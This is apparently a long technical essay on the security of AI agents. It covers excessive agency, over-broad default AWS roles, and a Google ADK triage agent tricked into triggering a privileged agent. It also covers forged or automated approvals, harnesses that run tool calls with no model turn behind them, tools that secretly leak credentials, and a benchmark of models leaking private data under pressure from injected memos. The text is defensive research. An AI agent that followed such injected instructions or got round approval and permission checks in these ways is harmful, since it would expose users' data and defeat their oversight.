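The damage a confused deputy can do depends on how much authority it has. OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, calls excess authority "excessive agency". Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* applies the term whenever a system lets an unexpected or manipulated model output cause damage, whatever led to that output. It attributes the problem to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy.

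Functionality is excessive when a tool can do things the task doesn't require. A developer who wants an agent to read documents might install a ready-made tool that can also edit and delete them. Permissions are excessive when the account behind a tool has more access than the tool needs. A tool meant to read a database might log in with an account that can also change records, or a tool meant for one user's files might use one that can open everyone's. Autonomy is excessive when the agent takes serious actions, such as deleting a user's documents, without confirmation.

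OWASP applies all three to an assistant that summarises incoming email but uses a tool that can also send email. An injected instruction could make this assistant forward private messages. The developer could prevent this by choosing a tool that only reads email, logging in with read-only access, or requiring the user to press "send".

The office assistant is harder to fix because its job includes replying to email, which requires both the function and the permission to send it. The developer can only restrict the recipients or ask the user to confirm. Whether an agent's functions and permissions are excessive depends on its task, and an agent can be dangerous even when it has only those its task requires.

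Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks for language model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. For that edition, OWASP (2026) tested its experts' judgement against data from thousands of security incidents.

### Default roles in Amazon's AgentCore toolkit

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running agents. Its starter toolkit can automatically create an agent's role, which is the set of permissions the agent runs with. In 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that these default roles covered the customer's whole AWS account when they should have covered one agent.

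An AWS permission specifies an action and the resources it applies to, and a wildcard (an asterisk) covers all resources of a kind. The default role used a wildcard that gave an agent access to every agent memory in the account. An agent that answers questions from the public could therefore read or alter the stored conversations of an agent that handles payroll. It would need the other agent's memory identifier, but the role also let it download that agent's packaged software, where Unit 42 found the identifier.

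The role also let an agent run code in any of the account's code interpreters. These have their own roles, so the code would run with the interpreter's permissions, which could be greater than the agent's. In that case the interpreter is a confused deputy. The memory problem is simpler, because the agent would be using its own permission, which it never needed. Both attacks require control of one agent first. Unit 42 describes what an attacker with that control could do, but doesn't report that anyone had done it.

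Unit 42 informed AWS in November 2025. AWS added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing, and told Unit 42 that these roles "should never be used in a production system". Unit 42 mentions no change to the roles. The fix therefore depends on developers reading the warning and replacing a role that already works.

AWS's current documentation page, *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime*, tells developers to write narrow policies for production. It adds that no single least-privilege policy for deployment suits every project, because projects use different resources. Its sample role for a running agent grants no access to memories but allows the agent to download packaged software from every repository the account has in a region.

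### A triage agent with a collaborator's account

Google maintains the Python version of its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building agents, in a public GitHub repository. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a Pillar Security report, describes two kinds of agent that worked on this repository. A triage agent read pull requests from anyone and could label and comment on them. A more privileged agent started only when someone with a trusted status, such as a collaborator, addressed a comment to it.

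The triage agent posted its comments through an ordinary user account with collaborator status. A stranger's pull request could therefore lead the triage agent to write a comment addressed to the privileged agent, which would start because the comment came from a collaborator. The check identified the account that posted the comment, but not the source of the instruction behind it. Tymshare's operating system had the same flaw, because it checked the compiler's licence without checking who had supplied the file name.

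The triage agent had only three tools, all suited to its job, so a reviewer looking for excessive functionality would have found little to remove. But a comment from the agent's account could trigger actions elsewhere, a problem that a list of its tools would not reveal.

Lisichkin demonstrated the attack on a copy of Google's setup. It gave access to a token that an attacker could use to edit other people's comments and make a malicious pull request look reviewed and approved, though a maintainer would still have had to accept the code. Another researcher had already made the triage agent on the real repository post a harmless marker, which showed that outsiders could influence it.

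Google hardened the repository and credited the report, but paid no reward because the attack relied on deceiving a maintainer. Shortly after the first discovery, Google had added another pair of agents with the same weakness. One analysed issues from the public, and the other wrote fixes when a trusted account asked for them. Lisichkin reported this pair on 5 June 2026, and Google had removed the workflows by early July. On 16 July it told him that an attacker's changes would have had to pass a further internal review before reaching the final code, and on 21 July it confirmed a fix.

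Lisichkin advises developers to give each agent its own narrow identity instead of a user's account. If its account had lacked collaborator status, the triage agent would have been just as easy to fool, but the privileged agent would have ignored its comments.

### What a human approver sees

OWASP recommends that a person approve high-impact actions before they happen. This helps when the person understands the action and has time to think about it. But the person approves a description of the action, so this safeguard depends on how accurately the description matches what the harness executes.

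An approval prompt may be accurate but uninformative. For example, it might show a short, routine-looking command that runs a script, and the user who approves it authorises everything in the script without seeing any of it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both.

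Descriptions can also be false, because the agent may write them, and an attacker who has influenced the agent can influence its explanation too. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested several approval designs with forged explanations and simulated approvers. One approver believed every explanation it received. A card with trustworthy details of the action protected this approver only if the design also left out the explanation. In another type of attack, the agent's request included a field labelled like the real target but with a different value. Simulated approvers can't show how often people would make these mistakes, but the results suggest that accurate information is not enough if misleading information appears beside it.

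A user who approves each action separately may not see what the actions achieve together, even if each one is described perfectly. For example, an agent might ask separately to read, summarise and send a confidential document. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes approval requests that restate the user's intent and show the combined consequence of the actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that instead ask the user to approve the whole plan at once. This interrupts the user less often, but the user must decide before the agent has read the documents and emails that will shape the plan's details.

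Sometimes software gives the approval that is meant to come from a person. Claude Dispatch, an Anthropic feature, let users send work from a phone or browser to an agent on their computer. In *ThisBash Escape* (2026), Weizman found that a browser extension with control of Anthropic's website could send instructions to that agent and click the approval buttons itself. The system treated a logged-in session as proof that the user had agreed. Anthropic acknowledged that the report was valid and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October 2026. Weizman argues that other Claude features share the design.

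*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar weakness in Claude for Chrome, which did not check whether a user's click was real. *CVE-2026-18236* (OSV, 2026) records forged tool confirmations in the ADK software.

More frequent approval requests don't solve these problems and may make them worse. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests tire users and encourage them to grant broad, lasting approval, which recreates the ambient authority that the requests were meant to limit.

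### Least privilege when the task is unknown

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task needs. A conventional program has a fixed purpose, so its developer can work out those permissions once. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model can act as many different programs, and that users, who often have no security training, decide which one by typing a request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that policies for agents have to be dynamic and specific to each task.

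Developers often settle for a simpler approach. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a trade-off between granting too many permissions in advance and interrupting the agent while it works. An agent summarising the open issues in one repository needs two read-only tools for that repository. If it may later have to fix a bug or publish a release, the developer can grant the permissions for all these tasks at the start or make the user wait for each one.

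Excess permissions were common before agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. Models also don't reliably choose the safer option themselves. The paper cites a test with 544 scenarios in which six of eleven agents used an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases where a less privileged one would have sufficed.

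*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) is more optimistic. Companies give employees permissions by role because nobody could set new ones for every task. An agent's task arrives as text that software can process, so a system can calculate the permissions when it assigns the work, and even a highly capable agent cannot misuse credentials it never received.

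This argument is sound, but it still leaves the problem of calculating the permissions correctly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that if a language model calculates them, nothing guarantees that they will follow least privilege. Mellafe Zuvic would keep model output out of the policy altogether, because an injection that corrupts a tool call could also corrupt the permissions meant to restrict it. A system can avoid that danger by calculating permissions from the user's request before the agent reads anything else, though it may still misunderstand the request.

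Some tasks also change as the agent finds new information. For the invoice, the office assistant could start with permission to read the builder's emails, open the quote and reply to the builder. Suppose the builder then writes that the architect has a revised quote. With only these permissions, the assistant has to stop and ask the user, who must judge whether the builder's remark is a good reason to contact the architect. Broader permissions would let the assistant write to the architect at once, but also to any other address in the builder's email.

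## Tool actions that the inspected text does not show

In most of the attacks described so far, text from a third party led the model to request a harmful tool call, so a filter had text to recognise. Other harmful tool actions involve no such text. Several harnesses have run tool calls that did not come from any model turn. Some tools also do more than their descriptions state, so an ordinary request can trigger an action that appears nowhere in the prompt.

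### Tool calls with no model turn behind them

After running a tool, the harness keeps the call and its result in the conversation history. Applications often save this history and reload it later, and some accept it from the user. A tool call in the history may therefore not have come from the model.

In August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented a pattern they call CoreBreak at the Black Hat USA security conference, in which a harness runs tool calls without checking that the model produced them. Harnesses from AWS, Google and the web development company Vercel had done this. The two researchers and trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, a security practitioner's analysis, both distinguish this from prompt injection because nobody has to deceive the model.

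AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes a flaw in the harness that AWS operates for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore customers. If the last message in a request contained a tool call, the harness could run that tool directly, skipping the model and the security controls attached to it. The sender had to be logged in and could use only the tools the developer had configured on that harness.

These limits reduce the risk, but the remaining risk depends on what the developer expected the model to prevent. Suppose a hotel gives its guests a chat agent with a refund tool and relies on the model to refuse refunds that break the hotel's rules. If the hotel's application passed structured messages from guests to the harness unchecked, a guest could have run the refund tool for any amount. AWS warns in its documentation that anyone who passes the login check has access to all the tools on the harness. Using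 the model as an access control, as this hotel does, is risky even without this flaw.

Google's flaw involved forged approvals in its Agent Development Kit (ADK). A developer can set up an ADK agent so that certain tools run only after a person confirms the call. OSV records that an attacker who could add or change events in the session history could forge such a confirmation and run a tool without authorisation. The software had omitted three checks:

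- whether the tool belonged to the agent that was running it
- whether the tool required confirmation at all
- whether the arguments in the confirmation matched those in the original tool call

The third omission weakened approvals in general. If the office assistant had run on ADK and asked to send a reply to the builder, a forged confirmation could have contained a different address, and the software would not have compared it with the original. Trackr.live points out that, before the repair, a stored approval alone was not proof that the call that ran was the one a person had approved.

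Vercel's flaws were in two packages that connect its AI development kit to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. These agents work in a sandbox, but a developer can give them tools that run outside it, for example to look up secrets or deploy software. A relay carries requests from the sandbox to those tools. According to *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the relay in the Codex package accepted requests from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. Other code in the sandbox, such as a malicious software package, could therefore use the outside tools without a request from the model. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026) records the same flaw in the OpenCode package.

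| Product | What an attacker needed | Severity out of 10 | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore harness | A login to the harness | 8.6 | AWS updated the service by July 31, 2026 |
| Google ADK for Python | A way to add or change events in the session history | 9.3 | Version 2.5.0 |
| Vercel's Codex package | Untrusted code in a Linux sandbox during a session with at least one outside tool | 6.3 | Version 1.0.29 |
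| Vercel's OpenCode package | The same as for the Codex package | 6.3 | Version 1.0.28 |

Google assigned the score of 9.3, and NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026) gives no independent assessment. Google assumed that the attacker needs no account, but according to trackr.live, this depends on how the developer has built the application. The site also found no public evidence that attackers had used any of the four flaws.

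None of these routes required the model to request the harmful call, so they would have stayed open even if the model had resisted every injected instruction. Filtering web pages and emails would not have helped either. The malicious package in Vercel's case, for instance, could act by running its code, without adding any text to the prompt.

### The open-source Strands kit

AWS's repair covers only the harness that AWS operates. That harness is built on Strands Agents, an open-source kit that developers can also use to build and run their own agents. According to trackr.live, in early August 2026 the kit's Python version still ran a tool call in the latest message without a model turn. The kit had no CVE of its own for this behaviour and no patched version.

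Strands had deliberately made the agent skip the model in this situation, and listed the change as a new feature in the notes for an earlier release. trackr.live describes the feature as a way to resume work when an agent stops after the model has requested a tool call. The harness can then run the tool without calling the model again. This is safe as long as every message in the history comes from the harness.

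The Strands Agents documentation treats this as a trust boundary. An agent trusts its message history, so developers should build it from their own application and not from anything a user can influence. A developer who has to accept history from users should remove any tool call at the end of it. This may need repeating, because deleting a message that contains only a tool call can leave another tool call at the end.

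The same Strands code can therefore be a useful feature or an architectural flaw, depending on the application around the agent. Users can supply a tool call by this route if the application accepts structured messages and passes them on unchanged, but not if it accepts only plain text. AWS's repair does not protect every agent hosted on AWS. trackr.live quotes AWS as saying that AgentCore Runtime, which hosts agents that customers have built, "provides no server-side protection" against tool calls in a caller's input.

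### Checking where a tool call came from

AWS titled its bulletin "Insufficient Input Validation" and fixed the flaw by validating input. The fix is a possible counterexample to the argument that input inspection misses architectural flaws.

The check that AWS added rejects any request whose last message contains a tool call written by the caller, whether or not the call looks malicious. It rejects a harmless call to read a calendar just as it rejects a call to delete a database. If the model produces a call with the same tool name and arguments, the harness runs it. A filter that received only the content of the two calls could not reject the caller's and accept the model's, because the content is identical. AWS states in its documentation that the harness checks a request's structure but "does not inspect the meaning of prompts".

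The objection is right that some runtime checks on input can detect an architectural flaw. A check on the input's structure or origin can do so if someone has recognised the flaw and written a rule for it. The runtime input filters discussed here instead classify text by its content.

AWS's rule also shows how difficult it can be to tell where a tool call came from by looking at the structure of a request. When a tool runs on the caller's side, the model requests the call, the caller's program runs the tool, and the next request contains both the original call and its result. AWS therefore can't reject every tool call that arrives in a request, so it rejects those in the last message, where a caller has no legitimate reason to put one. This prevents a caller from invoking the tool directly, but the caller could still supply a false result. Strands Agents warns that a forged result can misrepresent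 what a tool returned and influence what the model does next.

Vercel's repair links each tool call to a particular model turn. The relay no longer considers which process sent the request. Lutra Security's *AI SDK OpenCode Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* (2026) reproduces the official record, which describes how the repaired relay decides:

1. The software that connects the sandbox to the agent observes the model requesting a tool call.
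2. This creates an authorisation for that tool name and that exact input, which expires after a short time.
3. The relay accepts one matching request and no others.

If the office assistant used such a relay, an authorisation to email the builder would not cover a message to another address or a second copy of the same message. Malicious code in the sandbox would have to get the model to request a call before that call could be authorised.

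An origin check can establish that the model requested a call, but not that the user wanted it. If an email contains an injected instruction and the model follows it, the resulting call comes from the model and passes the check. Origin checks therefore need to work alongside rules about what a call may do.

Developers can also search an agent's logs for unauthorised tool calls. trackr.live proposes flagging every tool call that lacks a suitable model turn before it. The model normally runs again after receiving a tool's result, so an unauthorised call would look normal in a log that didn't record the order of events. A search that compares only the first model turn with the first tool call would miss any unauthorised call that came after a legitimate first turn. A better search links each tool call to the model turn that authorised it.

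Such searches depend on complete records. If the logging software drops the record of a model turn, a legitimate call looks like an attack. If the search uses the wrong name for tool calls, it returns nothing, just as it would on a clean system. trackr.live advises developers to test the search first on a log they know contains a tool call.

### Tools whose code does more than their description states

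A tool call can come from the model, match the user's request and still cause harm through the tool's own code. Santra and colleagues illustrate this with a weather tool that returns a city's forecast, as described. During every ordinary use, the same code also reads a file of credentials and sends the contents out in a header, a part of a web request that normally carries technical details.

Suppose the office assistant had this tool and its user asked whether it would rain in Lisbon. The model's tool call would contain the tool's name and the word "Lisbon", and the result would be a genuine forecast. A filter could inspect the question, the call and the result without finding anything suspicious, because the credentials would go straight from the file to the network and never enter the prompt. A check at the tool boundary that examined only the tool's name and arguments would pass the call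 too.

Santra and colleagues use the term description-code inconsistency for a disagreement between what a tool's description states and what its code does. If D is the set of things the description declares and C is the set of things the code can do, the tool is inconsistent when

D ≠ C

A tool can fail to do something its description promises, or do something its description omits. A backup tool might promise to encrypt files but store them unencrypted. The weather tool reads and sends credentials, which its description does not mention.

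Capability laundering occurs when an agent has a dangerous capability that appears in no tool's description. The weather tool is the simplest case because it contains the whole capability. Several tools can also produce such a capability together. In the earlier example of the leaked API key, no tool's description includes sending the key to a debugging service. Comparing each tool with its description can therefore miss laundering that depends on a combination of tools.

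An inconsistency between a tool's description and its behaviour is laundering only if the omitted behaviour is dangerous. A description that doesn't mention that the tool stores forecasts for an hour to save time is incomplete but probably harmless. Whether a behaviour is dangerous depends on what the agent is allowed to do. For example, sending diagnostic data to the tool's maker might be acceptable on a test machine and forbidden in a hospital.

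Capability laundering also differs from the hostile companion tools that Li and colleagues tested. Those tools needed descriptions that would get the model to call them alongside a popular tool, so the model's input contained evidence of the attack. The weather tool needs no such description because the user already wants a forecast, and its description can be identical to that of a legitimate weather tool.

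### Drift, malice and how often descriptions are wrong

A tool's code can drift from its description without any bad intent. For example, a programmer might add error reports to the weather tool that include the program's settings, among them a password. The programmer tests the forecast, which still works, and leaves the description unchanged. An attacker could cause the same leak by contributing malicious code to the tool or by compromising a package it uses.

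The code may not reveal whether the cause was honest drift or an attack. The credentials are exposed either way, but the response differs. After honest drift, the maintainer can remove the password from the reports and correct the description. After an attack, the developer also has to replace the stolen credentials and question everything else from the same source.

Santra and colleagues cite earlier studies that found that the descriptions and code of MCP tools diverged in 10% to 13% of cases. Such research has covered thousands of real-world tools, examining each one separately. Santra and colleagues do not separate drift from malice in this figure, so it does not show that one tool in ten is malicious. It is also not a rate of capability laundering, because a divergence may be harmless.

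Even so, the figure suggests that developers should expect to encounter wrong descriptions. If each tool had an independent 10% chance of an inconsistency, the chance that an agent with ten tools had at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

At 13%, it would be about 75%. Real tools are not independent, since many come from the same maintainers, and a developer who selects tools carefully may do better than average. Even so, a problem that is fairly rare in single tools can be common in whole agents.

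Some inconsistencies leave evidence in the tool call. Santra and colleagues describe MCP-FSD, a method for finding MCP tools that can read files outside the scope stated in their descriptions. In these cases, an attacker influences the arguments and the tool opens a file it should not. MCP-FSD confirms each finding by running the tool in a sandbox. If the argument named the file, a check at the tool boundary, configured with the permitted files, might stop the call. The check would have no such evidence for the weather tool, whose only argument is a city.

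### Ways to find or contain undeclared behaviour

Asking a second language model to review an agent's tools does not solve the problem if that model also receives only the descriptions. Santra and colleagues cite STRIDE GPT, which uses a language model to list likely threats from a system's design or description. Since it never reads the code, its analysis misses whatever the description leaves out. Access to the code helps, but Santra and colleagues warn that even then, language models tend to believe a tool's description and lose track of data that passes through many steps.

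Methods that reconstruct an agent's behaviour from its past runs miss any capability that has not yet had a visible effect. If the weather tool sent the credentials every time it ran, a record of its network traffic might reveal the leak. But if it sent them only when a particular setting was present, a developer could test the tool for weeks without triggering the leak.

Reading the code avoids both problems. ACaM, the analyser that Santra and colleagues built, works out each tool's capabilities from its code instead of its description. But the developer must have that code, and ACaM does not cover remote components whose code is hidden. Many MCP servers run on another company's computers, and that company can also change the code without changing the description.

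A developer can still limit what a tool can access. The weather tool cannot leak a credentials file that it has no permission to open, whatever its code contains. If it runs on another company's server, it has no direct access to files on the user's computer and receives only what the harness sends, such as the name of a city. An email tool on the same server is harder to contain because it needs a login to the user's inbox to work. Its operator could copy the messages in it, and the copying would not appear in the description, the tool call or the result.

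## Why inspecting inputs does not reveal these flaws

The weather tool leaks credentials that never enter the prompt, so even a perfect runtime input filter could not detect the leak. The argument that this limit applies to architectural flaws in general has four premises:

1. A runtime input filter judges the text on the channels it watches.
2. An architectural flaw is a fact about everything the agent could do, including things it has never done.
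3. The same text can be harmless in one agent and harmful in another that has different tools.
4. Some harmful flows involve no hostile text.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that a filter's results cannot show whether an agent has an architectural flaw. By premise 4, even a filter that detected every attack would fail to prevent some harm.

### One text, two agents

Suppose the builder's email contains a request to send a copy of the signed contract to an accounts office at a different address. An agent that can only read the inbox will at worst repeat the request in a summary. The office assistant can also open the document folder and send email, so it may send the contract.

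Let x be the text of the email and F(x) the filter's verdict on it. Let H(x, agent) be 1 if the text can lead that agent to do something its policy forbids, and 0 otherwise. Then

H(x, inbox reader) = 0

H(x, office assistant) = 1

The filter receives only x, so F(x) is the same for both agents. Blocking the email deprives the inbox reader of a harmless message, while passing it leaves the office assistant exposed. The address may even belong to the builder's accounts office, which would make the request legitimate, and the email's contents cannot confirm or rule this out.

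A developer who gives the office assistant a stricter filter than the inbox reader already knows, from looking at the tools, that the office assistant is more dangerous.

A filter could also receive a list of the agent's tools along with the text. It could then tell the two agents apart, so premise 3 would not count against it. But it would rely on the tools' descriptions, so it would treat an agent with the weather tool as harmless.

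Even a year of filter logs may not reveal the flaw. Suppose two companies each run an office assistant for a year. One assistant can write only to the user's existing contacts, and the other can write to anyone. If nobody attacks either assistant and both filters correctly pass every message, the two logs could be identical, although only the second assistant has the flaw. If attacks did occur, the logs would record the attempts but not what a successful attack could have done.

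### Data the agent may read but not send

The leaked API key and the weather tool both cause harm without hostile text, but Santra and colleagues constructed them as illustrations. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on a related failure, measuring how often models copy private data they are allowed to read into tool calls where that data is not allowed.

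Each session gave the model an invented customer profile with age, gender, income bracket and occupation. The model had to prepare a tool call with neutral background for a product offer. The benchmark's policy allowed the model to read all four attributes but not to include any of them in the call. A call that included them could still be valid in form and complete the task.

The experiment varied the pressure on the model and the clarity of the privacy rule. The lowest of the six pressure levels had empty fields for the attributes but no memo. At the other five, the prompt included a memo that presented the attributes as necessary. The mildest memo asked for whatever age information was available, and the strongest claimed that a compliance lead had overridden other instructions. Dong and colleagues treat the memo as text an attacker could have influenced. The privacy rule had four levels,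 from no rule to one that named the attributes and took precedence over any memo. Two DeepSeek models and three Anthropic models each ran every combination once, for a total of 6 × 4 × 5 = 120 sessions.

| Privacy rule in the prompt | Sessions | Sessions with a leak | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 66.7% |
| A general rule to minimise data | 30 | 18 | 60.0% |
| A ban on sending the four attributes without authorisation | 30 | 14 | 46.7% |
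| The same ban, tied to purpose and destination and ranked above any memo | 30 | 8 | 26.7% |

Of the 120 sessions, 60 leaked at least one attribute, including 40 of the 90 in which the prompt included a restriction. Sessions that leaked exposed an average of 3.25 of the four attributes. Under the strictest rule, neither DeepSeek model leaked, but the three Claude models still leaked in 8 of 18 sessions.

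Rates for individual models ranged from 20.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku's figure may be too low because the scoring software looked for leaks only in the tool's arguments, which it could extract from just 14 of Haiku's 24 responses.

The number of leaks without a memo matters most for premise 4, because a filter might recognise a manipulative memo. Dong and colleagues do not report leaks by pressure level, but each DeepSeek model leaked in all six of its sessions without a privacy rule, including one with no memo. Each model therefore disclosed private data when the prompt contained nothing hostile, apparently because the tool call had fields for it.

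In those two sessions, the prompt did not mention the restriction, so the disclosure was hardly the model's fault. It still broke the benchmark's policy, and the input contained nothing for a filter to block. The sessions show that such disclosures can happen, but two are too few to estimate how often.

The experiment has other limits. It used one artificial task, and the researchers captured the tool calls locally without sending them anywhere. They didn't test an input filter, and the Claude models they used are older than Anthropic's current ones.

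Monitoring the model's responses to the user would also have missed many of the leaks. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions, and none of their responses in those sessions contained the wording that Dong and colleagues treated as a sign that a model was knowingly making an exception.

### Noninterference

The benchmark's policy specified where data could go. Security researchers can state such policies precisely using noninterference, a property that Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined for systems with several users in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees.

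Let w be a sequence of commands from various users, and let ⟦w⟧ᵤ be what user u sees after the system has carried out w. Let p_G(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if

⟦w⟧ᵤ = ⟦p_G(w)⟧ᵤ for every sequence w and every user u in G′

In other words, if someone removed all of G's commands from the history, nobody in G′ could notice.

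The same formula covers secrecy and protection from tampering. With the user in G and the builder in G′, it requires that the user's secrets stay hidden from the builder. With strangers in G and the payment service in G′, it requires that strangers' emails not influence payments. In Goguen and Meseguer's example of protection from tampering, the commands for creating, changing and deleting a file are assumed not to interfere with a certain user. If the file did not exist at the start, the system will always report to that user that it doesn't exist, whatever anyone does with those commands.

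As an example of a violation, suppose two office assistants reply automatically to quotes from builders. The user can store a budget limit, which builders should not learn. Assistant A always promises an answer on Thursday. Assistant B promises an answer on Monday if the stored budget is below the quote, and on Thursday otherwise. A builder sends a quote for €45,000.

| Budget the user has stored | Assistant A's reply | Assistant B's reply |
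|---|---|---|
| None | Thursday | Thursday |
| €50,000 | Thursday | Thursday |
| €40,000 | Thursday | Monday |

Assistant B violates noninterference. When the user stores a budget of €40,000 and the builder then sends the quote, the builder sees "Monday". If the user's command is deleted, leaving only the quote, the builder sees "Thursday". A builder who knows how Assistant B works therefore learns from "Monday" alone that the quote is over budget, even though a search of the reply for the budget would find nothing.

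If the budget is €50,000, both assistants receive the same text and send the same reply, so that run cannot distinguish the secure assistant from the insecure one. The run with "Monday" would not prove a leak by itself either, because an assistant that always promised Monday would produce the same run. Detecting the leak requires comparing runs with different budgets.

Full noninterference is too strict for most real assistants. The user may want the assistant to tell the builder that the quote is too high, and that reply has to depend on the budget. Practical policies therefore need authorised exceptions.

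### Why one run is not enough

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the general reason why noninterference requires a comparison. It represents a run as a trace, the sequence of states the system passes through, and a system as the set T of all its traces.

Many security rules are trace properties. A trace property is a set P of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if

T ⊆ P

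One can check such a rule by judging each run separately. For example, if a rule forbids a program to write to the network after reading a file, any run in which the program does so is a violation, whatever happens in its other runs.

A hyperproperty is a set **H** of acceptable systems. A system satisfies it if

T ∈ **H**

Noninterference needs this extra level because a run is acceptable only if the system has a matching run without the secret commands in which outsiders see the same things. Clarkson and Schneider write that information flow is tied to "correlations between (not within) executions". Every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty and not a trace property. They do not prove this for all information-flow policies because researchers have no universally accepted definition of one.

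For some of these policies, two runs are enough to prove a violation. A tester can run a program twice with the same public inputs but different secrets, then compare the outputs an outsider would see. If the program is deterministic and these outputs differ, it leaks. If they match, the program may still leak for another pair of secrets, so a proof of security has to cover every pair.

This kind of testing is harder with language models because their outputs vary even when the input stays the same. Dong and colleagues had this problem when they tested whether a forbidden income figure could influence a tool call without appearing in it. They gave two DeepSeek models incomes of $75,000, $175,000 and $275,000 and kept everything else fixed. Of the 60 matched pairs of calls with different incomes, 58 differed. But all 120 pairs with the same income also differed, mainly in their wording and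 in one status field, so the differences between calls with different incomes were not evidence of a leak.

The product tier, a field with a few fixed values, was a more useful measure. It remained "standard" in all 60 calls, so the researchers found no sign that income had influenced it. In 30 control calls, the policy allowed income to determine the tier, and both models chose the expected tier every time. The test could therefore detect such an influence. The negative result applies only to these models, fields and prompts.

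### What a monitor can enforce

A program that monitors an agent at work can observe only the current run. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies such a monitor can enforce by observing a program's steps and stopping it if the next step would violate the policy. The monitor has no information about later steps or other possible runs. Firewalls and most operating system protections are monitors of this type. A runtime input filter has even less information because it receives only incoming text.

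Schneider proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A safety property rules out some bad event that a monitor can recognise after finitely many steps and that no later step can undo. Access control is a safety property because an attempt at a forbidden operation is such an event, but a ban on information flow is not, because a violation may not be recognisable in any single run.

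A monitor can still prevent information flow by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider gives the example of a monitor with two states. In the first, the program may send messages. Once the program reads a file, the monitor switches to the second state and stops the program if it tries to send anything.

If the budget is in a file, this rule prevents Assistant B from revealing it. But the rule also blocks Assistant A's harmless reply if Assistant A has opened any file for another reason. Schneider warns that a stricter policy may forbid runs that the original allows, and that the strictest policy forbids everything. Under the two-state rule, the office assistant could not compare the invoice with the quote on file and then answer the builder.

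Blocking more runs can create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, chosen arbitrarily on each run. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so an observer cannot learn the secret from the set of possible outputs. If only the runs that output the secret bit are left, an observer can read the secret directly. This cannot happen with safety properties, which still hold when a monitor removes runs.

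Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider later corrected parts of Schneider's account in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* and extended the analysis to mechanisms that rewrite a program. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguished actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a harness can block a request to a tool on another company's server, but once it lets the request through, it cannot control what the server does with the data.

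Under Schneider's theorem, monitors can still enforce safety properties. "Send files only to the user's contacts" is one such property, and a check at the tool boundary can enforce it. But enforcing this rule doesn't detect the flaw that makes it necessary. If the assistant never tries to send a file to a stranger, monitoring provides no evidence of whether it could. Schneider excludes compilers and theorem provers from this class of monitors because they analyse a program's code to deduce facts about all its possible runs.

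### If a filter stopped every trigger

An undetected flaw that only incoming text can trigger is harmless if nothing ever triggers it. For example, if a filter blocked every text that could make the office assistant send the contract to a stranger, the contract would be safe from that attack, and the developer might reasonably work on something else first.

This protection would last only as long as the filter covered every channel. If the developer later added a calendar tool and forgot to filter its results, anyone who could send the user an invitation would have a new way to reach the model, and the email tool could still send the contract anywhere.

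Developers would also find it hard to show that a filter stops every trigger. Which texts are triggers depends on what the agent's tools can do together, so a developer would first have to look for toxic flows, the flaws that the filter was supposed to make harmless. Blocking all outside text would avoid this analysis, but it would also prevent an assistant from reading email.

Other flaws need no injected instruction. Even a filter that caught every injected instruction would not have stopped the weather tool's leak, the unauthorised tool calls in the CoreBreak cases, or the disclosures the DeepSeek models made without a memo.

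### A monitor that has more than the text

Some runtime checks do much better because they receive more information. Dong and colleagues built a prototype that examines each tool call before the harness executes it. For every protected value, the prototype has a record of the value's source and the purposes, destinations and fields the policy permits. It takes these facts from the application and ignores any claim of authority in the model's output or in retrieved documents.

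In a check based on 12 of the earlier synthetic sessions, the prototype blocked all 12 calls that copied a prohibited profile. In a second check, it blocked nine prohibited calls and allowed three authorised ones. These checks show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how well it would protect a live agent. The prototype recognises exact copies of protected values and certain derived values that a developer registered in advance, so it would miss a paraphrase. Systems that label data and enforce rules based on those labels take the same approach further.

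Such a check is "more than an input filter" because it receives information that a filter does not, whether or not it succeeds. To use this prototype, a developer must supply that information by recording the source of each protected value, registering each tool's destination and writing down which data may go where. This is a large part of the work of finding an architectural flaw, and installing a text classifier requires none of it.

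### Models that resist injection better

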